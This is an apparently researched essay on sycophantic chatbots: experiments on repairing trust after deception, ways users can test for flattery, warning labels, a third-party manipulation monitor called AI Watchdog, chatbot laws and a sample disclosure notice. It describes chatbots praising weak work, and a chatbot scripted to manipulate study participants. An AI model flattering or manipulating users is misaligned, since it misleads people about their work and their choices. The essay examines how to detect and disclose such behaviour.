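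A promise sped up recovery among people who had not been lied to. It raised passing by 58 points in round 3, but people who received no promise had almost caught up by round 6. Among people who had been lied to, the same promise raised passing by only about 7 points in round 3. The apology had no significant effect on passing in either group. The differences within the third column of the table, including the 73%, could be due to chance.

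Among people who had not been lied to, the promise did not change long-run passing, but it raised their final rating of the partner by more than a point. A chatbot company that measured only use, or only opinion, could misjudge how far its users had forgiven it.

The finding that trust never fully recovers after deception rests on a projection from a few rounds of honest behaviour. Because the lies worked at first, more of the deceived participants passed their money in round 2 and lost it. Part of their later caution may reflect that larger loss. The apology was also rather poor, because it expressed regret for taking the money but did not mention the lies, explain them or offer to pay anything back. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a fuller apology might have done better.

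In other respects the game made trust easy to recover. Participants could see, without risking anything, that the partner had become honest, whereas a user who has left a chatbot never sees its later answers. Repayment is also easier to recognise than a frank opinion. A participant can see at once that $9 is half of $18, but a novelist who reads that her second chapter drags cannot immediately tell whether the chatbot has become honest or merely less polite.

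Users may see flattery as an error or as deceit, and this partly determines which half of the experiment it resembles. What the chatbot said when they asked may also matter. A user who simply received too many compliments resembles the participants with a greedy partner. A user who asked for an honest opinion and was told the praise was honest received something much closer to the note about the $12.

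### Robots that apologise

Experiments with robots have produced less consistent results. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) reviewed earlier studies of robots that apologised. Three found that the apology repaired trust, three that it did not, and one that it made matters worse.

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested what happens when a robot keeps failing. In their experiment, described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded to them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The school's *Robots who goof* gives examples of the wording from a similar study by the same researchers, in which a robot loaded the wrong boxes onto a conveyor belt. To apologize, the robot said "I'm sorry I got the wrong box". In the denial, it insisted that it had picked the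 correct box and that something else must have gone wrong.

After three mistakes, none of the four responses had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a summary of this research, reports that apologies, explanations and promises ended up working about equally well and that denials were consistently the least effective. Denial worked better than apology in Kim and colleagues' study of the accountant accused of dishonesty, but the people judging the accountant had only an accusation to go on, while the robot's co-workers could see the wrong box. Denial can also provoke people when the offence concerns integrity. In *I don't believe you* (2019), participants were more likely to retaliate against a robot that broke its word during a game if it then denied doing so.

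An apology may improve how people feel about a machine more than what they expect of it. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested a robot that apologised after failing at construction-style tasks. The apology only partly repaired trust, and it improved people's view of how the robot communicated more than their view of its competence. After one failure, 90% were still willing to try again, but after two only 63% were. A similar recovery would restore the wrong kind of trust in a flattering chatbot, because users had no reason to doubt its manner.

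Explanations can restore more trust, though perhaps not at once. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that at one point refused to come and help. Half heard only "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. Trust fell sharply in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5. By the end of the game, it had returned to 7.89 in the group that got the explanation, nearly its starting level, but only to 6.21 in the other group. However, the explanation showed that the robot had a good reason to refuse. The usual explanation for flattery, that training rewarded users' approval, doesn't justify it and implies that the next compliment may have the same cause.

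In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. Trust fell less when the robot repeated one kind of failure than when it failed in three different ways, presumably because people can get used to a predictable fault. Flattery is also repetitive, so this result is mildly encouraging. But Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot promised to improve and then failed again. Trust fell further than when the robot had made no response. A company that announces the end of flattery before achieving it may therefore lose more trust than one that says nothing.

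### An update that raised trust above its starting level

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), one message did more than restore trust. The researchers asked 300 people to judge whether an AI had correctly named a series of pictures. Half the participants saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat. Others were shapes the researchers had invented or little-known animals, such as the markhor. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right in 80% of the first ten trials, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

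Before the final ten trials, most participants read a message in which the AI acknowledged that their trust had declined, then either apologised, denied responsibility, promised to improve or reported that its underlying model had been updated. The rest got no message. On a seven-point scale, trust had dropped by about 0.7 of a point during the bad spell. The update message raised it to slightly above its original level. People who read that message ended up about 0.7 of a point more trusting than those who got no message, and about a full point more than those who read the denial. The apology was the second most effective message, and the promise was only slightly more effective than no message.

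Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's accuracy improve from 20% to 80%, and the groups differed only in what they had read, so the differences between them don't show that a real improvement restores trust when words alone do not. Participants had no evidence of an update beyond the announcement and a six-second pause that Pareek and colleagues added to make it convincing. The AI was also no more accurate at the end than at the start, so its accuracy didn't justify any trust above the starting level.

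The result still helps to explain why an announced fix can be persuasive. Some participants doubted that a machine could feel regret or keep a promise, but software does receive updates. An update also suggests an innocent cause for the earlier errors. One participant said the message had made them less suspicious that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose. OpenAI's statements in spring 2025 similarly offered ChatGPT users a technical cause and a technical remedy. If users reacted as these participants did, many would have been reassured before seeing any new answers.

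### A chatbot that corrects itself

In the robot experiments, people had no relationship with the machine before it failed. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) came closer to ordinary chatbot use. In that study, 120 people talked for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite dishes. Drew made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from a web page or from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

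| Who corrected the claim | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness (out of 7) | Drew's expertise (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections worked about equally well against the false belief, but Drew kept more credibility when it corrected itself. Several participants took this as a sign of honesty. When the correction came from elsewhere, some reinterpreted Drew's earlier friendliness. One participant in the Dr. Kerry group felt Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" an intention to lie. Another thought Drew had seemed credible only because it was so pleasant.

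Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. But they measured credibility only at the end, so their results show that the chatbot was more credible in the self-correction group than in the others, not whether its credibility fell. Their statistical tests imply that they analysed about 102 people, not 120. With roughly 34 people in each group, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

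The larger limit in applying this result to flattery is that Drew made only one factual error. Correcting it took one true sentence about spinach, which anyone could look up. A chatbot that has praised a user's work for months would have to say which compliments were undeserved and replace them with a sound appraisal, and the user could not easily check either. The participants who reinterpreted Drew's friendliness may be a better guide to flattery than the average ratings, because in flattery the pleasantness is itself the fault. One false claim about health was enough to make Drew's pleasantness look like a trick to them.

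### Why an apology from a flatterer proves little

Most research on chatbot apologies has left out flattery, sometimes deliberately. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies for a biased suggestion, an invented reference and a mistaken booking time. People generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but for the biased suggestion they preferred ones that acknowledged the hurt. The researchers included only errors that fit within a single response, that a user could plausibly detect and that the chatbot could successfully repair. They excluded flattery under these criteria, which also largely explain why it is hard to apologise for.

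Another difficulty is that a sycophantic chatbot would apologise anyway. Suppose a user writes, "You've been flattering me, haven't you?" A chatbot that has stopped flattering might well say yes, but so might one that agrees with whatever the user says. If both would apologise 95% of the time, the apology has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the user's opinion of whether the chatbot has stopped flattering them. ChatGPT's confessions to Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres have this problem, since each man had already accused it.

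An unprompted correction is better evidence than a prompted one. If a chatbot says it was too generous about chapter three and that the dialogue is stilted before the user has expressed any doubt, it isn't just agreeing with the user. Drew's corrections were also unprompted, which may be partly why they impressed people. Even so, the specific criticism matters more than the apology, because the user can reread the dialogue to check the criticism but can't check whether the regret is sincere.

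Among people whom Drew corrected, those who had disclosed more about themselves changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38), while in the other two groups there was practically no such relationship. This finding comes from a few dozen people and concerns a true correction. But if closeness makes a chatbot's account of its own errors more persuasive, the users most attached to their chatbot could also be at greater risk of believing a false assurance that the flattery has ended.

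### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

The people who asked for GPT-4o back, only months after OpenAI had publicly apologised for its flattery, did not necessarily trust its judgement. The Reddit users who defended the flattery mostly valued its warmth, and few of them seem to have been defending the chatbot's opinion of their business plans. Others may have wanted GPT-4o back because they preferred its prose or had spent months learning how to get good work out of it.

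The protests can't show how common each motive was, because people who had stopped trusting GPT-4o had no reason to campaign for it, and some who did campaign may not have known about the flattery. A better test would have let protesters choose between the two models for different purposes, such as chatting at the end of a bad day, judging a manuscript, and answering a question about a drug's side effects. Someone who chose GPT-4o only for the chat would have been distrusting it selectively, perhaps with good judgment.

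A successful fix can feel like a loss to these users. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the flattering default more than the version that judged claims on their merits, so a company might lose trust by removing the flattery and gain trust by restoring it. Users' approval helped cause the problem, and it is an unreliable measure of whether a fix has worked.

### How a user could tell that the flattery has stopped

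Users can look for evidence of a fix in published tests. AI companies describe their own tests of a new model in documents called system cards, and outside researchers run others. A company could aim to reduce a measure like the rate of excess praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues reported, and users could look it up.

A lower average rate of overpraise would be welcome, but users still couldn't infer from it how much to trust the next compliment. Overpraise varies so much with the subject and the wording of the request that the average may be far from the rate for a particular user's poems. A model that never praised anything would also get a perfect score, but users couldn't judge the quality of their work from its lack of praise.

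Users would learn more from knowing how often the model praises good work and how often it praises weak work of the same kind. With those two rates, they could work out how strongly a compliment indicates good work. Vennemeyer and colleagues' comparison of warranted and actual praise comes closer to this than their headline rate does. If a new model's praise rose steeply with the quality of the work, unlike GPT-5.4's, that would be real evidence of a fix.

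Users can also run a small test of their own, provided they include good work as well as bad. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an updated chatbot is honest, still flatters or has become indiscriminately harsh, with the rates from the draft-review examples:

| Type of chatbot | Praises good drafts | Praises weak drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 20% |
| Flattering | 98% | 90% |
| Harsh | 10% | 2% |

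If a user submits two drafts they know to be weak and the chatbot criticises both, the probability that it is a flatterer falls below 1%. But the probability that it is honest rises only from 33% to 40%, because a harsh chatbot would be even more likely to criticise both. If the user also submits two good pieces, perhaps by an accomplished writer whom the chatbot will not recognise, and it praises both, the probability that it is honest rises to 96%. An honest chatbot would judge all four correctly only 41% of the time, so one wrong verdict is no reason to stop trusting it.

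People already do something like this without being asked. Participants in Pareek and colleagues' study used the AI's answers about familiar pictures to decide whether to believe it about unfamiliar ones. Their odds of agreeing with it about an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just named a familiar one correctly. This is sensible when the two tasks are alike, but it would mislead a user who checked an updated chatbot on chemistry, found it accurate and concluded that it had become honest about essays.

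The result of such a test can also stop being valid when the model changes. Participants in Schweitzer and colleagues' study believed they were dealing with the same person throughout, and that person's record built up from round to round. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot while keeping the chatbot's name, and may do so without an announcement, as OpenAI did in April 2025. A user who has good reason to trust the current version may need to submit the same drafts again after the next update.

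## How an AI's flattery could be disclosed

Users can test only the current version of a chatbot, but the company that runs it can also examine earlier ones. It knows when it released and withdrew a flattering model, can test that model on work of known quality, and often still has the conversations. In its two posts about the April 2025 update, OpenAI gave the dates and the likely cause. It did not report how often the model gave undeserved praise, or help users decide what to do about feedback they had received while the update was live.

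Researchers have tested labels and alerts on people using chatbots, which provides direct evidence about warning users in advance. They have not yet tested notifying users who have already relied on an AI's praise. The case for doing so has to draw on research about human advisers, false test scores and faulty machines.

### What each disclosure lets a user do

| Disclosure | Example | What the user can do |
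|---|---|---|
| General label | A banner warning that the chatbot may flatter | Read every answer more warily |
| Measured rate | Figures for how often it praises good and weak stories | Work out what a compliment is worth |
| Alert during the conversation | A pop-up beside a flattering reply | Reconsider that reply before acting on it |
| Notice afterwards | A message with the dates and the kinds of feedback affected | Find old verdicts and get new ones |

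A general label warning that a chatbot may flatter users is easy to add, but users learn little from it because it would be true of almost any chatbot. They cannot tell whether to discount a compliment slightly or ignore it. The labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made people trust the chatbot a little less, but it probably kept most of its influence over them.

A measured rate gives users something to calculate with, provided the company publishes separate figures for good and weak work in each subject.

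An alert can flag a flattering reply when the user might act on it. This requires a program that can recognise flattery, but the chatbot's developer could use such a program to rewrite the reply instead. Alerts therefore make most sense when they come from a third party that cannot change the chatbot.

Of the ways to disclose flattery, only a notice sent afterwards can correct praise that a user has already believed. It comes too late to prevent that mistake, but it may come before the user spends more money on the plan the AI praised.

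### When human advisers disclose a conflict of interest

Telling people about a bias can leave them worse off. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators, who earned more for accuracy, saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but got advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

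Advisers who profited from high estimates exaggerated more when the estimators knew about this conflict of interest. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than without the disclosure. The same could happen when a chatbot marks an essay. Suppose it adds two points and the user subtracts nothing, which leaves the user off by two. If a label then leads the user to subtract one point but the inflation grows to four, the user is off by three.

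Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have expected the discount and tried to offset it, or they may have felt less obliged to be fair to someone who had received a warning.

In 2013, Sunita Sah, working with Loewenstein and Cain, found that when advisers disclosed that they would gain from a recommendation, people trusted it less but felt more pressure to follow it, and were more likely to do so. Refusing would have seemed like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure eased if the disclosure came from a third party, if the adviser did not know that the person had seen it, or if people could decide in private or change their minds later.

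Insufficient discounting carries over to chatbots more easily than the other mechanisms because it depends only on the listener. The estimators knew the direction of the bias in the advice but not its size, and a user who reads a general label is in the same position.

A chatbot can offset a warning only if the warning affects its input or its training. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled out the first possibility in their experiment by withholding from the server which disclosure each participant had seen. But if a commercial chatbot's instructions or its user mention the warning, the chatbot could reply that this time its praise is sincere. Training could have the same effect more slowly. If users who have read the warning stop giving a thumbs-up to "good" and give one only to "extraordinary", a model trained on those ratings would use "extraordinary" more often.

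Warning users about flattery can create a feeling of having done one's duty, which is more relevant to the company than to the chatbot. Staff who have added a warning label may treat fixing the flattery as less urgent. The label may also help the company's lawyers even if it does nothing for users, since some American state laws require companies to warn people about risks.

Reluctance to accuse the adviser seems least likely to matter. Most people use chatbots in private and can return to a decision later, and Sah and colleagues found that both circumstances eased the pressure to follow advice. Users who have grown fond of a chatbot may be an exception, because they might find it awkward to refuse its recommendation after it admits to flattering them. A message from the company or an outside body, shown apart from the conversation, would reduce this risk.

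### An experiment with alerts

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts from an independent monitor. A separate language model checks each exchange for five kinds of manipulation. When it detects one, a cartoon dog beside the chat window barks, and a message appears with the suspected kind and a question for the user to consider.

In the experiment, 150 people in the United States planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation about social media with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to manipulate participants in ten of its 28 replies, twice in each of five ways. To flatter them, it complimented their taste or instincts and then made a suggestion. In the other manipulative replies, it favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in an unrelated topic or gave mildly harmful advice. After each attempt,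 participants chose whether to go along with it.

Each of the five groups had 30 people:

| Intervention | How often participants followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alerts that needed no reply | 53.7% |
| Alerts that needed a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alerts that needed no reply made a statistically significant difference. The reduction was 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 28, estimated from the spread of the results. The two briefings had effects close enough to those of the alerts that we cannot establish from this experiment whether alerts work better than advance warnings.

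Participants did not seem to become more aware of the manipulation. Those who got alerts without having to reply rated its presence at 3.12 out of seven, compared with 3.51 for those who got no help. All participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% flagged none of the ten manipulative ones. This is almost the reverse of Ibrahim and colleagues' result with labels. But the groups were so small that Poonsiriwong and colleagues could have missed a modest rise in awareness, and they treat the result only as evidence against a large one.

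The researchers did not report results for flattery by group, so it is unknown how well the alerts worked against it. Across all five groups, participants accepted 77.0% of the suggestions that came with a compliment, the highest rate for any kind of manipulation, and flagged only 4.0% of those messages. However, accepting a suggestion after a compliment is not a mistake if the suggestion is good.

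The choice of hotel is easier to judge, because the one the chatbot promoted had lower ratings and cost more. Half of the participants without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got alerts that didn't require a reply. But the hotel choice accounts for only about 4 points of the 18-point reduction. The rest could include harmless suggestions that participants rejected because of an alert, which would be overcorrection. The trip to Paris was also hypothetical, so participants had little reason to weigh the advice carefully.

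An independent monitor also has to read the whole conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of respondents considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They argue that a monitor should run on the user's device, although their prototype ran on a server.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure that chatbot users know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that it usually is. In every group in their experiment, including the one that saw no label, 98 to 99% of participants knew that they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

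California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Operators of companion chatbots must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. For users they know are minors, they must also repeat the disclosure and suggest a break at least every three hours.

These rules address impersonation and may well be useful for that, but they do not require a company to disclose flattery. The information they require made no measurable difference to a chatbot's influence in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment or in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's.

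New York has gone further by banning chatbots from flattering minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051 on 28 October 2026, as Levy reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) prohibits 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". It covers general assistants as well as AI companions, but exempts narrow tools such as customer service bots.

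The ban protects minors and any other user the operator has not verified as an adult by an approved method. Operators face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order them to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. But the law does not define flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues would call "great job" sycophantic only if the child had not earned it, but a cautious operator might remove deserved praise too. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

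The New York law also does not require operators to notify people who have already been flattered. But if an operator complies by giving a plainer chatbot to everyone who has not proved their age, an adult could check for flattery by submitting the same story before and after the age check and comparing the answers.

California passed another chatbot law in September 2026. According to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse), the law limits emotional manipulation of children and requires safety assessments and independent audits. An auditor who tests for manipulation could also measure undeserved praise, although the reported requirements do not mention this.

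The clearest official request that companies notify users afterwards came in a letter dated 9 December 2025 from 42 attorneys general, representing 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They sent it to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* quotes their demand that companies "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs.

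The attorneys general also asked for permanent on-screen warnings, recall procedures, independent audits, and published timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs (Fox Rothschild, *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs*, 2025). They define sycophantic output to include excessive flattery and agreement, as well as replies that fuel anger or urge impulsive actions. Because their request for notices concerns "potentially harmful" outputs, a company might reasonably conclude that it doesn't cover undeserved praise for a user's novel.

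Storyboard18 (2025) compared the proposed notices to data breach notices. A company can often find out whose records leaked, but it cannot tell who received an undeserved compliment without judging each person's work. It would be easier to notify everyone who asked for feedback while the flattering model was in use.

The attorneys general wanted commitments by 16 January 2026, but such joint letters have no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out. OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns, while Microsoft declined to comment, according to Friedman's *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (2025). Neither company committed in its response to notifying anyone.

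In October 2026, eight states, five of which had signed the letter, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

### A sample notice

A useful notice would identify the period, the outputs affected and the measured rate. It would also list what the company had tested and found unaffected, and explain how to have old work reassessed. It might read like this:

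A company could disclose its chatbot's flattery in a notice like this one, in which the company, dates and figures are all invented: "From 3 March to 28 April, our chatbot Quill praised people's writing and business plans whether or not they were good. You asked it for feedback on six pieces of work in that period. We have since tested the same version on 400 pieces that independent readers had already judged, half of them good and half weak. It called 94% of the good pieces 'strong', but also 82% of the weak ones. If it called your work strong, that is almost no evidence that the work is good, but it does not mean the work is bad. Quill also left out serious faults and chose facts that supported people's plans, so if you now have other reasons to believe in your work, we suggest checking whether they came from Quill. Its arithmetic was as accurate as before, as were its answers to factual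 questions when users did not suggest an answer. We have not tested its medical or legal answers. You can open a list of your six pieces and ask the current version to review any of them. We will not give it your name or the earlier review. In the same test, the current version called 78% of the good pieces strong, and 24% of the weak ones. An outside auditor has checked these figures. Before a major decision, we suggest asking someone who knows the field but does not know you."

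The dates help users avoid discounting feedback from a time when the chatbot flattered less. The reason for including them is theoretical and rests on Conlon and Schwardmann's model, in which a discount can persist after the flattery it was meant to correct has stopped. Dates could mislead users if the ordinary model flatters too, so the notice also gives the current version's rates.

With the two rates, users can work out how much the praise should have changed their opinion. An author who thought their story had a 30% chance of being good should have raised that to only about 33% after Quill's praise. Chance variation in a test of this size would put the result between about 31% and 35%, so a company would not need a very large study. If the current version also calls the story strong, that praise alone justifies raising the original 30% to 58%. Researchers have not tested whether ordinary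 users can draw the right conclusion from two percentages, so the notice also states the conclusion in words.

The disclosure includes a paragraph about omitted faults and chosen facts because users can discard the compliments but still believe the reasons behind them. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme than agreement alone did. The advice to check where later reasons came from is a short version of the fuller debriefing that worked better than a simple retraction in Ross and colleagues' study. Those students heard the explanation from a researcher soon after the test, so a paragraph emailed months later may do much less.

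Some evidence supports listing the unaffected outputs, though only by analogy. Longoni and colleagues' participants generalised less from one algorithm's failure when they had read that the others were different. Chatbot users may also limit their distrust to the affected outputs if they have a reason to. But a list may not be enough, because Keller and Rice's participants relied less on a perfect aid when another was faulty.

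The company must also disclose the limits of the list. The default model in Naveed and Fain's tests often abandoned correct answers under pressure, so a company that had tested its model only on neutral questions could not truthfully declare all factual answers safe.

Offering a new review gives users an alternative to believing the old verdict or throwing the work away. The chatbot does the new review without seeing the earlier one, so it cannot simply agree or disagree with it. Benoît and colleagues' essay writers learned a good deal from kindly worded feedback, so users might also learn from the new review if its criticism is accurate. Nobody has measured how many users would accept such an offer, or whether a second verdict from the same company would change their minds.

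The sentence saying that the work may still be good is meant for people like the Reddit user who abandoned a project after learning that the encouragement had been routine. It is also unknown whether that sentence would have helped this user.

The notice should probably arrive outside the chat. Sen and Lee found that a chatbot can preserve its credibility by correcting itself, but users should believe this notice without trusting the compliments again. Sah and colleagues' results also support separating the disclosure from the adviser.

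A company could test the whole notice by sending it to users in random order, in batches over a week or two. Before the last batch went out, it could ask users who had and had not received the notice to rate their own work, and compare how often each group accepted correct answers to unrelated questions. The delay would have to be short, because users still waiting might act on the old praise.

### Needless alarm, habituation and silence

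False alarms make up a larger share of alerts as flattery becomes rarer. In the AI Watchdog group that could dismiss alerts, the monitor flagged about 87% of the scripted manipulations but also about 23% of the other replies. About a third of the alerts were therefore false by the experimenters' script, even though more than a third of the chatbot's replies were manipulative.

If the same monitor checked 1,000 replies from a chatbot that overpraised in 15% of them, as GPT-5.4 did in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests, it would flag about 324. About 192 of those alerts (59%) would be false. A monitor for detecting only flattery might do better, since this one had to detect five kinds of manipulation.

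A notice sent afterwards would also reach people who deserved their praise. If 30% of the work that users showed Quill was good, about a third of the pieces it called strong would be good. Some of these writers would worry needlessly, at least until they got a new review. Others would not care because they had only asked about something minor, such as a limerick.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite one reassuring result, a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which people learned about manipulative techniques in advance. Participants became better at telling reliable from unreliable information without becoming distrustful in general. But those experiments concerned misinformation, and participants were not learning that someone had misled them for months.

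Habituation is a greater problem for labels and alerts than for notices. According to research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people pay less attention to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slows the decline. A permanent banner, like the one the attorneys general requested, never changes. Alerts on a third of all replies would soon become tiresome too. The AI Watchdog session lasted only 30 to 40 minutes, so its results cannot show whether people would still heed the dog in a second week of use. Users might read a yearly notice, but would probably start deleting notices if one followed every small update.

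Companies also have good reasons not to disclose flattery. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who learned what the chatbot was trying to do judged the campaign behind it more harshly and favoured stronger penalties against it. An AI company that frankly disclosed flattery could expect some of the same reaction, and its own figures might be quoted in a lawsuit. A company that never measured the flattery would have no figures to disclose. Under New York's law, a company that admitted flattering 1,000 minors could face penalties of up to $25 million, if each minor counted as one violation.

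Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by penalizing companies less if they measure and report flattery promptly, and more if they conceal it. They would also need to give auditors enough access to check the reports. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr similarly argue that disclosures of purpose can mislead people if nobody verifies them. To verify a notice about flattery, an auditor would have to run the model that flattered users, so companies would need to keep the versions they withdraw.
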